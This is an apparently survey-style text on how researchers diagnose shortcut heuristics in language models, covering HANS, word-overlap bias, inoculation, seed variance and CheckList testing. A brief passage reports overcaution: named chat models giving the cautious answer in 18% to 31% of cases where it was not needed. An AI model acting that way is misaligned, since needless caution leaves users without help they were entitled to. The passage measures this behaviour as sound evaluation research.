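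BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap conflict cases varied widely by construction. It was 39% on conjunctions, 25% on prepositional phrases, 18% on relative clauses, and 0% on both passives and subject-object swaps. A conjunction item pairs "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor". A subject-object swap, such as "The judge called the lawyer" with "The lawyer called the judge", seems no harder than a conjunction item.

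BERT's 39% accuracy on the conjunction pairs that weren't entailments overstates how well it could tell them from entailments, because it also answered "non-entailment" to 23% of the conjunction pairs that were. Its accuracy on those support cases was therefore 77%, its lowest on any kind of support case.

The constituent cases had an even larger gap. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time, but it never rejected "The lawyer danced". It seems to have learned that "if" makes the clause right after it uncertain, but not that it does the same to the main clause.

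### How much of the failure comes from odd sentences

Models could fail on HANS more because of its unusual sentences than because of overlap. To check this, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested the same models on HANS and on ordinary MNLI pairs in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis words. BERT scored 82.5% on the MNLI non-entailments and 12.9% on those in HANS. RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT trained on about ten times as much text, scored 93.6% on the MNLI set and 56.2% on HANS. Joshi and colleagues warn that part of the drop on HANS may come from constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences starting with "probably".

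This is a fair warning, but their comparison changes the amount of word overlap as well as introducing template sentences. In HANS, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, whereas most of the MNLI pairs probably had at least one new word. In the SNLI results of Rajaee and colleagues, described in the previous section, BERT's accuracy on non-entailments fell from 83.0% to 13.3% once the overlap was complete. Those results involved no template sentences, yet the two figures are nearly the same as the ones Joshi and colleagues found. Complete overlap could therefore account for most of BERT's drop, although some of SNLI's labels for such pairs are wrong.

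### How people did

McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS too, because the models' scores would mean little if people failed in the same way. They kept answers from the 95 crowd workers who got ten simple control questions right and rejected 105 others. The 95 averaged 76% accuracy, while three linguists who didn't know about the project averaged 97%.

HANS is clearly harder for people than MNLI, on which crowd workers scored 92% in a study by Nangia and Bowman. Some HANS sentences are known to mislead readers. When psychologists showed people "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

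But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas the models got nearly all of the entailments right and very few of the non-entailments. If the workers had relied on overlap, they would have shown the same imbalance. Their overall accuracy of 76% is harder to interpret, because they spent about nine seconds on each pair and the researchers had already dropped more than half of the participants.

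### Retraining on similar sentences

The models might have failed because they couldn't represent the right rule, or because MNLI provided too little training signal for them to learn it. To find out which, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, added them to MNLI's training set (an increase of about 8%), and retrained all four models.

BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, ESIM 99% or more, and SPINN at least 90%. DA still got only 26% of the lexical-overlap conflict cases right. It had to fail on some because it doesn't use word order and so can't distinguish sentences that differ only in who helped whom. On MNLI, BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points, while DA lost 6.4 and SPINN 3.1.

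These scores show that three of the architectures can handle the sentences, but a model could also get them by memorizing the templates. The researchers therefore ran five more rounds, each time leaving six of the thirty kinds of pair out of the added data and testing on those six. In several cases, they left out the support and conflict versions of a construction together. BERT's results on these are the most informative:

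| Construction left out of the added data | Conflict cases: MNLI only | Conflict cases: with added data | Support cases: MNLI only | Support cases: with added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Opening adverbs ("probably", "certainly") | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
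| Clause after "unless" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Main clause next to an "unless" or "although" clause | 0% | 17% | 100% | 97% |

The first three rows show real transfer, since BERT learned to reject the conflict cases and still accepted the support cases. The 100% score in the fifth row does not show the same transfer, since BERT had switched from accepting almost everything to rejecting almost everything, including the valid inference from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran".

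Passives show this most clearly. In one round, all the passives in the added data were entailments, and BERT scored 0% on passives that weren't. In another round, none of the added passives were entailments, and BERT scored 0% on passives that were. Both times, it had apparently learned to give all passives the one label it had seen them with.

A last test used the comparison sentences of Dasgupta and colleagues, which HANS doesn't contain. The added data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

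### Is the cause the data or the architecture?

McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to MNLI. Yoav Goldberg had shown that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. But after training on MNLI, it got every subject-object swap wrong. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the information, and that training on MNLI hadn't taught it how that information bears on inference. They didn't rule out the architecture as a partial cause, because SPINN had learned more from the same data than ESIM and DA had.

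Retraining with 30,000 examples can't fully settle whether BERT already represented the grammar, since that many examples are enough to teach a model something new. Using far fewer is more informative. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, reasoned that if BERT already represented the grammar and had only failed to connect it to the task, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others too. If it lacked the grammar, it would need many examples of each.

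They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled each resulting pair non-entailment. Adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, raised BERT's average accuracy on the lexical-overlap conflict cases from 28% to 71%. (The 28% differs from the 16% above because it is an average over the 100 runs in which McCoy and colleagues had found large differences between copies of BERT.) Tripling the number of added pairs raised accuracy only to 73%. Shuffling the words and assigning random labels didn't help, so the added examples had to contain real grammar.

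With the largest set of added pairs, accuracy on relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, although none of those pairs were designed to teach relative clauses. This is good evidence for a missing connection, at least for BERT. However, accuracy on the lexical-overlap support cases fell from 96% to 77%. The subsequence conflict cases improved moderately, from 5% to 23%, while passives barely improved, from 1% to 13%. Min and colleagues think BERT may lack a good representation of passives.

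The evidence that models differ is just as strong. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same MNLI data for longer than usual. A BERT with random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS overall, which is what the heuristics would give. Ordinary BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found a similar range, from 50% for a tiny BERT to 80–82% for RoBERTa-large.

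Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Bhargava and colleagues found no real improvement between BERTs with 4 million and 42 million parameters, but ALBERT, a variant that reuses its parameters across layers, reached 67% to 69% with 11 million. The training software also mattered, since ordinary BERT averaged 54% with one program and 69% with another. All of these models were trained on the same MNLI pairs, so counting those pairs could not have predicted the differences.

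Pretrained models still need some conflict cases to learn from. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Pretraining seems to help a model learn more from a few such cases.

Their results by heuristic fit this too. Ordinary BERT averaged 76% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, 59% on the constituent part and 53% on the subsequence part, and the smaller version of RoBERTa showed the same order. Separating the nested counts in the HANS paper gives 189 MNLI counterexamples for lexical overlap alone, 58 for constituents, and 14 for subsequences that aren't constituents. So the models did best where MNLI had the most counterexamples. With only three groups, this could be a coincidence,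 or the subsequence templates could just be harder.

Rajaee and colleagues got a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They first trained BERT on all of MNLI, then trained it further on the examples that a simpler model couldn't learn or soon forgot. This raised accuracy on the HANS conflict cases from 29% to 56%. When they removed the 782 non-entailments with complete overlap from the second stage, accuracy was still 50%. But BERT had already been trained on those pairs in the first stage, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have reached that accuracy without them.

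### How little training it takes

Another approach is to test a model before and after fine-tuning to see whether the heuristic appears. A pretrained model can attempt NLI without any training on the task if researchers turn each pair into a fill-in-the-blank question, with the premise before the blank, the hypothesis after it, and "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the possible answers. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large this way in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, it scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, its MNLI score rose to 84.3%, but its HANS score fell to 54.8%. Its accuracy on the lexical-overlap conflict cases dropped below 10%.

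Rajaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT and reported the two halves of HANS separately:

| Training examples per label | MNLI | HANS support cases | HANS conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% |

They conclude that the bias comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The top row is weak evidence for this, because a model that can hardly do the task has little chance to show a bias. Utama and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence, since RoBERTa-large did better on HANS before fine-tuning than after.

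The speed of the change is more surprising, because BERT had been trained on only 96 pairs, 32 for each label. According to the HANS paper, only 0.6% of MNLI's pairs have complete overlap, so more than half of random samples of 96 would contain no such pair. BERT therefore can't have learned the heuristic from how often it worked. It may have learned a looser link between shared words and entailment and applied it to complete overlap, or pretraining may have made word matching an easy feature to use.

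Balancing the training data didn't prevent models from learning the overlap heuristic either. Rajaee and colleagues drew samples with equal numbers of each label at four levels of overlap, which should have removed most of the link between overlap and label. With 512 examples per label, BERT still averaged 87% accuracy on the support cases and 16% on the conflict cases, though results varied a lot between samples.

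This makes the 2,158 support cases look less important than the HANS paper suggests, since BERT can learn the bias with few or none of them. The conflict cases seem to matter more, because they can lead a model to drop the heuristic later in training. The number needed depends on the model. The 261 in MNLI were enough to help RoBERTa-large considerably but did not help a BERT without pretraining.

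## Does failing the test show that the model uses the suspected heuristic?

The four models in the HANS paper got nearly every support case right and nearly every conflict case wrong, as a model that relied on word overlap would. These results don't by themselves show that the models relied on it, but researchers still make that inference. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2 on MNLI and treated poor performance on HANS as a sign that the model "is likely using these heuristics".

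This argument goes from an effect to one of its possible causes, so it is only as strong as the case against the other causes. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers. If H is the claim that the model uses the heuristic, and F is the observed pattern of failures, then:

odds(H after the test) = odds(H before the test) × p(F | H) / p(F | not H)

A model that uses the heuristic will almost always fail a well-built diagnostic test, so p(F | H) is close to 1. The strength of the evidence then depends on p(F | not H), the probability that a model without the heuristic would fail in the same way. A failure multiplies the odds that the model uses the heuristic by about ten if this probability is 0.1, but only by about two if it is 0.5.

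### Other explanations for the same failures

The model might fail because it lacks the grammar that the test requires. For example, a model that can't interpret passives can't work out who paid whom. If it guessed, it would score about 50%, and the HANS scores were far below that. But it might instead rely on the words that the sentences share, and would then be using the heuristic because it lacks the grammar. The experiments by Min and colleagues suggest that missing grammar isn't BERT's main problem, except perhaps with passives.

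Unfamiliar sentences are a bigger problem for the stress tests of Naik and colleagues than for HANS, which controlled for how often each verb appears in MNLI. The "word overlap" stress test adds "and true is true" to sentences, which nobody writing for MNLI would do. Researchers don't agree on what this test measures. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes it as exploiting sensitivity to high overlap, although the added phrase lowers the overlap.

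Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the test on three newer models and found that neither low overlap nor the odd phrase explains the errors well. XLNet's accuracy, for example, fell from 89% on ordinary MNLI to 71% on the test. If either explanation were right, repeating the phrase should have lowered accuracy further, because it makes the sentence odder and adds more words that the premise lacks. Instead, accuracy rose, and with five repetitions it was almost back to normal.

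The three models also made different mistakes. BERT and XLNet mostly mislabeled entailments as neutral, as a low-overlap heuristic predicts, while 89% of RoBERTa's errors were neutral pairs labeled as entailments. Their accuracies, which were between 61% and 71%, do not show this difference.

Some failures come from wrong labels. McCoy and colleagues found that all 100 of their copies of BERT got the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs in MNLI's development set wrong. One pair's premise says that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and its hypothesis adds "said the report". MNLI labels this pair an entailment, though the premise mentions no report. Wrong labels matter less for HANS, because its labels follow from the grammar of its templates. People also made about as many errors on its entailments as on its non-entailments, which a systematic labeling problem would not produce.

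The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is a different heuristic that gives the same answers. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trained NLI models on graphs that show who did what to whom, without the sentences themselves. Such models are unlikely to learn the subsequence heuristic because their training input has no word sequences. The paper suggests that they may match the graphs' variables instead. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their variables. This is only a guess about what the models learned, and it can't be confirmed with HANS, because the same pairs would mislead both a model that matched variables and one that matched words.

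### What happens when overlap is low

HANS has the same limitation for word overlap itself. Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from the premise, so the test can't distinguish a model that responds to the amount of overlap from one that only checks whether the hypothesis contains a word missing from the premise. Rajaee and colleagues were able to separate the two by testing models on SNLI pairs with every level of overlap.

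BERT and RoBERTa both had a strong bias toward entailment that almost disappeared once the hypothesis contained a few words not in the premise. RoBERTa labeled 82% of the non-entailments as entailment when overlap was complete, but only 7% when overlap was between 80% and just under 100%. For true entailments, its accuracy fell more steadily, from 99.7% at complete overlap to 68.6% when overlap was above zero but under 20%.

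Rajaee and colleagues call the errors at low overlap a "reverse bias" toward non-entailment. They tested three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. All three improved BERT's score on HANS, but none helped much with these errors. Someone who looked only at HANS would have thought the methods had made the model less dependent on overlap in general.

A model with no overlap bias could still do worse on low-overlap entailments than on low-overlap non-entailments, because the entailments may be harder. Inferring "People are outside" from "A couple sits in the grass" takes some knowledge about couples and grass. Low-overlap non-entailments can be very easy, as when a sentence about a woman sitting in a tree with a white bird is paired with one about a woman beating eggs for breakfast. The evidence for a bias is stronger when overlap is complete. BERT was wrong most of the time on pairs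 like the one with the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug", where the premise has "young lady". Labeling that pair correctly takes little outside knowledge.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues proposed a general way to tell whether the training data or the model causes the failure. They call it inoculation because it exposes the model to a small dose of the test. They start with a model trained on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test set and the challenge set. They then continue training it on a few challenge examples, stopping once its accuracy on the original development set hasn't improved for five passes through the data. They then measure its accuracy again on the original test set and on challenge examples not used in training.

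| Outcome | Challenge set | Original test set | What Liu and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy rises to about the original level | Accuracy stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | No change | No change | The model has a weakness that some exposure doesn't fix |
| 3 | Accuracy may or may not rise | Accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their label proportions or misleading cues |

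They applied this to five of the NLI stress tests with two models from the HANS paper, ESIM and DA. The last two columns of the next table give the scores of the newer models that Aspillaga and colleagues trained on MNLI, without inoculation:

| Test | ESIM and DA after inoculation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | | 86% | 90% |
| Word overlap | Outcome 1 | 61% | 64% |
| Negation | Outcome 1 | 57% | 59% |
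| Spelling | Outcome 2 | 80% | 85% |
| Length mismatch | Outcome 2 | 84% | 88% |
| Numerical reasoning | Outcome 3 | 57% | 65% |

On the word-overlap and negation tests, 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, were enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap. On the spelling test, neither model improved much, and a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better.

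The newer models' scores fit the first two outcomes quite well. Better models trained on the same NLI data still failed the tests where inoculation had indicated a problem with the training data, but they mostly passed those where it had indicated a problem with the model. The length test adds little evidence because ESIM had lost only 2.5% on it. The newer models had also seen far more text in pretraining.

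The numerical reasoning test shows why the third outcome is useful. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, which is far too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer over 80% of the test correctly. For example, 35% of the hypothesis sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral. ESIM had probably learned a few such rules, and its accuracy on MNLI dropped.

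*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a check for this problem in tests that combine images and text. The check splits the test set into parts, usually five, trains a model without the images on all but one part, and scores it on the remaining part. If that model does well, the test contains cues that give away answers. The equivalent for NLI would be to leave out the premise.

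Inoculation also has limits. If nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, the model can learn to give that label, so Liu and colleagues left out the antonymy test, where every answer is "contradiction". More seriously for the question here, Outcome 1 doesn't identify the heuristic. After training on 100 sentences ending in "and false is not true", a model may have learned only to ignore that phrase, as the results of Naik and colleagues suggest. The experiments by Min and colleagues are more informative because the benefit spread to constructions they hadn't added.

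### One hundred copies of the same model

Chance in training is another reason to be careful. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI all had a held-out accuracy of about 84%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the held-out pairs on average. On the HANS conflict cases for lexical overlap, they scored anywhere from 5% to 55%:

| Conflict cases | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
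|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| All subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |

All the copies learned from the same examples, so the training data alone can't have determined how much each copy would rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data about equally well, and that which one a model reaches depends on small accidents.

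Some evidence suggests that these solutions differ in kind and not just in degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a result by Juneja and colleagues, who studied the "loss landscape", or how a model's training error changes as its weights change. They found that the copies that did well on the lexical-overlap cases lay in a separate low-error region from those that did badly.

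Still, the training data seem to have ruled out many outcomes. Even the best copy wrongly accepted 45% of the lexical-overlap conflict cases, while every copy got at least 93% of the support cases right. A prediction from MNLI that BERT would lean toward "entailment" on these sentences would have been right about all 100 copies. A numerical prediction would have been accurate to within a few percentage points for passives but could have been off by more than 40 for subject-object swaps.

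The HANS paper tested a single copy of BERT, which scored 16% on the lexical-overlap conflict cases, one standard deviation below the mean of the 100 copies. An average copy would have led to the same conclusion about BERT, but the failure would have looked less severe. Small differences between models on HANS mean little unless the researchers trained each model several times.

### When old failures are blamed on new models

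Even if a model does use the suspected heuristic, its successors may not. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. His main example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In 2017, Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each paragraph, and the answers of leading systems got much worse. Papers kept citing the result as a fact about deep learning in general, long after those systems were out of date:

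| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | With misleading sentences (harder version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. Bowman points out that the errors had halved within two years. Citing the old result for newer models therefore exaggerated the problem. But the problem hadn't gone away, since a sentence that doesn't mislead people still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points.

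Part of the cause is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader of that literature would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Developers also deliberately carry successes over to the next generation of models and try to remove the failures.

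Bowman is more critical of tests made up of examples a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes can score zero on such a test. So could a careful person, because people disagree about many NLI labels and the test could include only pairs where that person was in the minority. He therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

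HANS meets this standard reasonably well. Its sentences were chosen for their grammar, not because a model had failed on them, so the selection didn't guarantee low scores. But the cases are designed so that the heuristic either works or fails, and the scores don't measure how often a model will go wrong on ordinary text.

Bowman thinks more is at stake than accurate citations. He expects companies that see a system working to stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't understand language, even when those researchers warn about real harms. He also worries that researchers who underestimate current models won't prepare for the risks of much more capable ones.

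He attributes much of the problem to attempts to counter hype, which seems too generous to the researchers in some of his examples. Researchers who propose a fix need a problem to solve, and an old failure is a convenient one. Careless citation is probably enough to explain other examples.

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, accept that unfamiliar input no longer makes language models fail completely, but argue that shortcut learning is "still there for the latest LLMs" and that claims of robustness need more caveats. Part of their evidence is that these models fail when familiar tasks are changed slightly. Rogers and Luccioni take this to suggest that the earlier successes came from narrow heuristics. They too infer a heuristic from a failure, so their inference needs the same checks. Their argument doesn't conflict with Bowman's rule, which would only require a new test for each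 new model.

### Evidence that would strengthen the inference

A heuristic often predicts how errors should vary as well as where they occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of whether language models can choose maintenance actions for industrial equipment, checked for a suspected word-matching shortcut in this way. In 60.4% of its questions, at least one word from the question appeared in exactly one of the answers. Replacing those words with a placeholder lowered accuracy somewhat, as expected if models used the shortcut, while accuracy on the unchanged questions moved by only 0.05 points. If models were matching words, the loss should also have grown with the number of matches. Instead, it peaked at about 4 points for two matching words and fell to 1.5 for three or more, so word matching probably isn't the main explanation.

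Graded tests can also reveal a heuristic behind correct answers. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models would recommend walking or driving to a car wash 50 meters away, a question that many chatbots got wrong. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The suspected heuristic is to walk when the distance is short. The study varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly seven models preferred one answer over the other. It did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should matter.

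A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance, so its curve would be flat. None of the seven curves was flat. Each had much the same shape as the model's coffee-shop curve, shifted toward driving. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving for every version of the original question, but its preference still changed with distance. It got the answer right because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

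Matched support cases prevent the opposite mistake, which is to credit a model with the right rule because it passes the conflict cases. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. They scored each model by its selectivity:

S = p(cautious answer | requirement present) − p(cautious answer | requirement absent)

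A model that always gives the cautious answer gets every conflict case right but has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 got 100% of the conflict cases right but also gave the cautious answer in 18% of the trials where it wasn't needed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92% and 31%. Similarly, one method that Rajaee and colleagues tested raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS conflict cases from 29% to 62% but lowered its accuracy on the support cases from 98.5% to 72%. Some of the apparent improvement came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

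Human controls help identify disputed labels and confusing questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, people gave the cautious answer in 96% of the cases that required it and 10% of those that didn't. These figures slightly overstate human accuracy because the researchers chose which questions to keep using the same ratings. The pattern of human errors is usually more useful than the average score. If people fail mostly on the conflict cases too, either the questions are misleading or people use the heuristic as well.

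Testing the same conjecture in more than one way also helps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two requirements from psychology. Measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from measures of other things (discriminant validity). BERT's errors on HANS and on SNLI's complete-overlap pairs meet the first requirement, since the HANS examples come from templates and the SNLI pairs from crowd workers. The "word overlap" stress test can't add to this agreement, despite its name. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) similarly advises test designers to check whether errors correlate with a feature they didn't mean to test.

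The most direct evidence comes from changing only the suspected cue, as McCoy and Linzen did when they deleted negation words. This is difficult because the result can depend on what replaces the cue. When Li and colleagues changed either the distance or the purpose of the trip in the car-wash question, the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the purpose if they replaced each phrase with a contradictory one, but 1.2 to 19 times as much if they used neutral wording. They relied on the distance curves instead of these ratios.

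Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated such edits. One language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a particular word, and a program keeps those that are statistically linked to a label in the training data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second one checks the result. For each original example *x* and its edited version *x′*, the researchers measure the change in the probability of the linked label:

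Δp = p(label | *x′*) − p(label | *x*)

If the probability drops by enough on average, the researchers conclude that the model uses the pattern. When an example contains several suspected patterns, the method normally removes them together, so the researchers may attribute the effect of one pattern to another.

On MNLI, the method confirmed nine of ten patterns in BERT but only six in RoBERTa, which didn't respond to the patterns linked to contradiction. On a sentiment task, it confirmed none, and training the model to ignore the patterns didn't help.

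## What do behavioral checklists test, and where do their test ideas come from?

A behavioral checklist starts from a skill that the task requires, such as handling negation, rather than from a suspected shortcut or cue, as most of the tests described so far do. It measures how often a model fails on simple examples of that skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the best-known example, CheckList, from software testing. CheckList treats the model as a black box, so the tester needs the model's answers but not its code, weights or training data.

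### Capabilities and test types

CheckList is a table that the tester fills in. Its rows are capabilities, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency.

The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The last two types compare a model's answers before and after the change, so they also work on unlabeled text.

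The examples below come from sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The failure rates are for Google's commercial system:

| Test type | Example | The model fails if | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | its answer isn't "negative" | 76.4% |
| Invariance | In a tweet about an airline's first flight to Cuba, "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | its answer changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1 | 20.8% |
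| Directional expectation | "You are lame." added to a tweet complaining about an airline | its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

The first test starts from the idea that negating a positive verb makes a sentence's sentiment negative. The tester turns one such sentence into a template, "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and lists words for each slot. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and longer lists can give hundreds. The correct label for every sentence is "negative", so nobody has to label them individually. The failure rate is the share of sentences the model gets wrong.

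The software also suggests words for the slots. Given "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa generates words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative lists.

### Failures in three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on movie reviews. Negation was hard for most of them:

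| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

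BERT was right on 91.5% of held-out movie reviews that contain a negation, and RoBERTa on 93.9%. BERT's score was therefore a poor indicator of how badly it would do on the second and third rows.

The models' errors in the last row are weak evidence about how they handle negation. The right answer there is "neutral", but the movie reviews used for training had only positive and negative labels, so anyone who knew the training labels could have predicted these errors. BERT and RoBERTa also failed on most neutral sentences without a negation, such as "The company is Australian" (94.6% and 81.8%).

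In duplicate-question detection, a model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa both scored about 91% on the ordinary benchmark, higher than people score. But RoBERTa failed 78% of the time when one question had an extra word that changed its meaning, such as "accredited" in "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" BERT failed 98% of the time to tell "before 10pm" from "after 10pm".

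A larger BERT had an F1 score of 93.2 on the SQuAD reading comprehension dataset. But given that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, it always answered "Who is not an actor?" with the wrong name. It also failed 82.9% of the questions about who did something first or last, and all the questions that required matching "he" and "she" to a man's and a woman's name.

### A missing skill or a shortcut?

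Unlike a test for a shortcut, a capability test usually doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. If a model fails, the tester knows that it didn't apply the right rule, but not which rule it applied instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that minimum functionality tests are particularly good at exposing shortcuts, and they conclude that the duplicate-question models probably rely on such shortcuts. One shortcut they name is giving too much weight to names. In one test, they kept a question's first word and its names and rewrote the rest. The models classified about 30% of these pairs as duplicates, which is consistent with this shortcut. In another test of the same capability, they changed a name in only one of the two questions, for example from Donald Trump to John Green. The models classified 30% to 35% of those pairs as duplicates, which suggests the opposite fault, giving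 too little weight to names.

Comparing related tests can rule out a shortcut as well. With only two possible answers, a failure rate near 100% reveals what the model said. These are RoBERTa's results on four tests of who did what to whom:

| Pair of questions | Order of the names | Right answer | RoBERTa's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Reversed | Duplicate | Not duplicate (98.6%) |
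| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | Same | Not duplicate | Duplicate (100%) |
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?" / "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Reversed | Duplicate | Not duplicate (100%) |
| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | Reversed | Not duplicate | Duplicate (100%) |

The first three rows fit the simple rule that two questions are duplicates if the names come in the same order, but the fourth contradicts it. Word overlap doesn't explain the results either. In each of the last two pairs, the two questions use the same words in a different order, yet RoBERTa gave the pairs opposite answers. RoBERTa lacks the skill, but these tests don't show what it does instead.

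One of the reading-comprehension results does identify a shortcut. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is", BERT answered "Who is a doctor?" with the man's name 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time. The bias was reversed for "secretary", where BERT wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. The grammar is the same in all four cases, so a general inability to handle negation can't explain the difference, and BERT must be using the link between gender and occupation.

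### What testers draw on

CheckList doesn't require access to the training data, so its test ideas come from its list of capabilities, testers' knowledge of the task, and known failures. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that earlier researchers had found models to be sensitive to typos and changed names.

"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports two user studies. In the first, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system spent about five hours with CheckList. The team already had its own tests for negation and emojis, and added new ones whenever it or a customer found a bug. It still came up with about 30 tests. There was time to run roughly 20 of them, and these revealed many unknown bugs. Some ideas came from knowing how people write online, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou". Others concerned unstated expectations. For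 example, "There was no AC" is a complaint only if the customer expected air conditioning. This study had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code.

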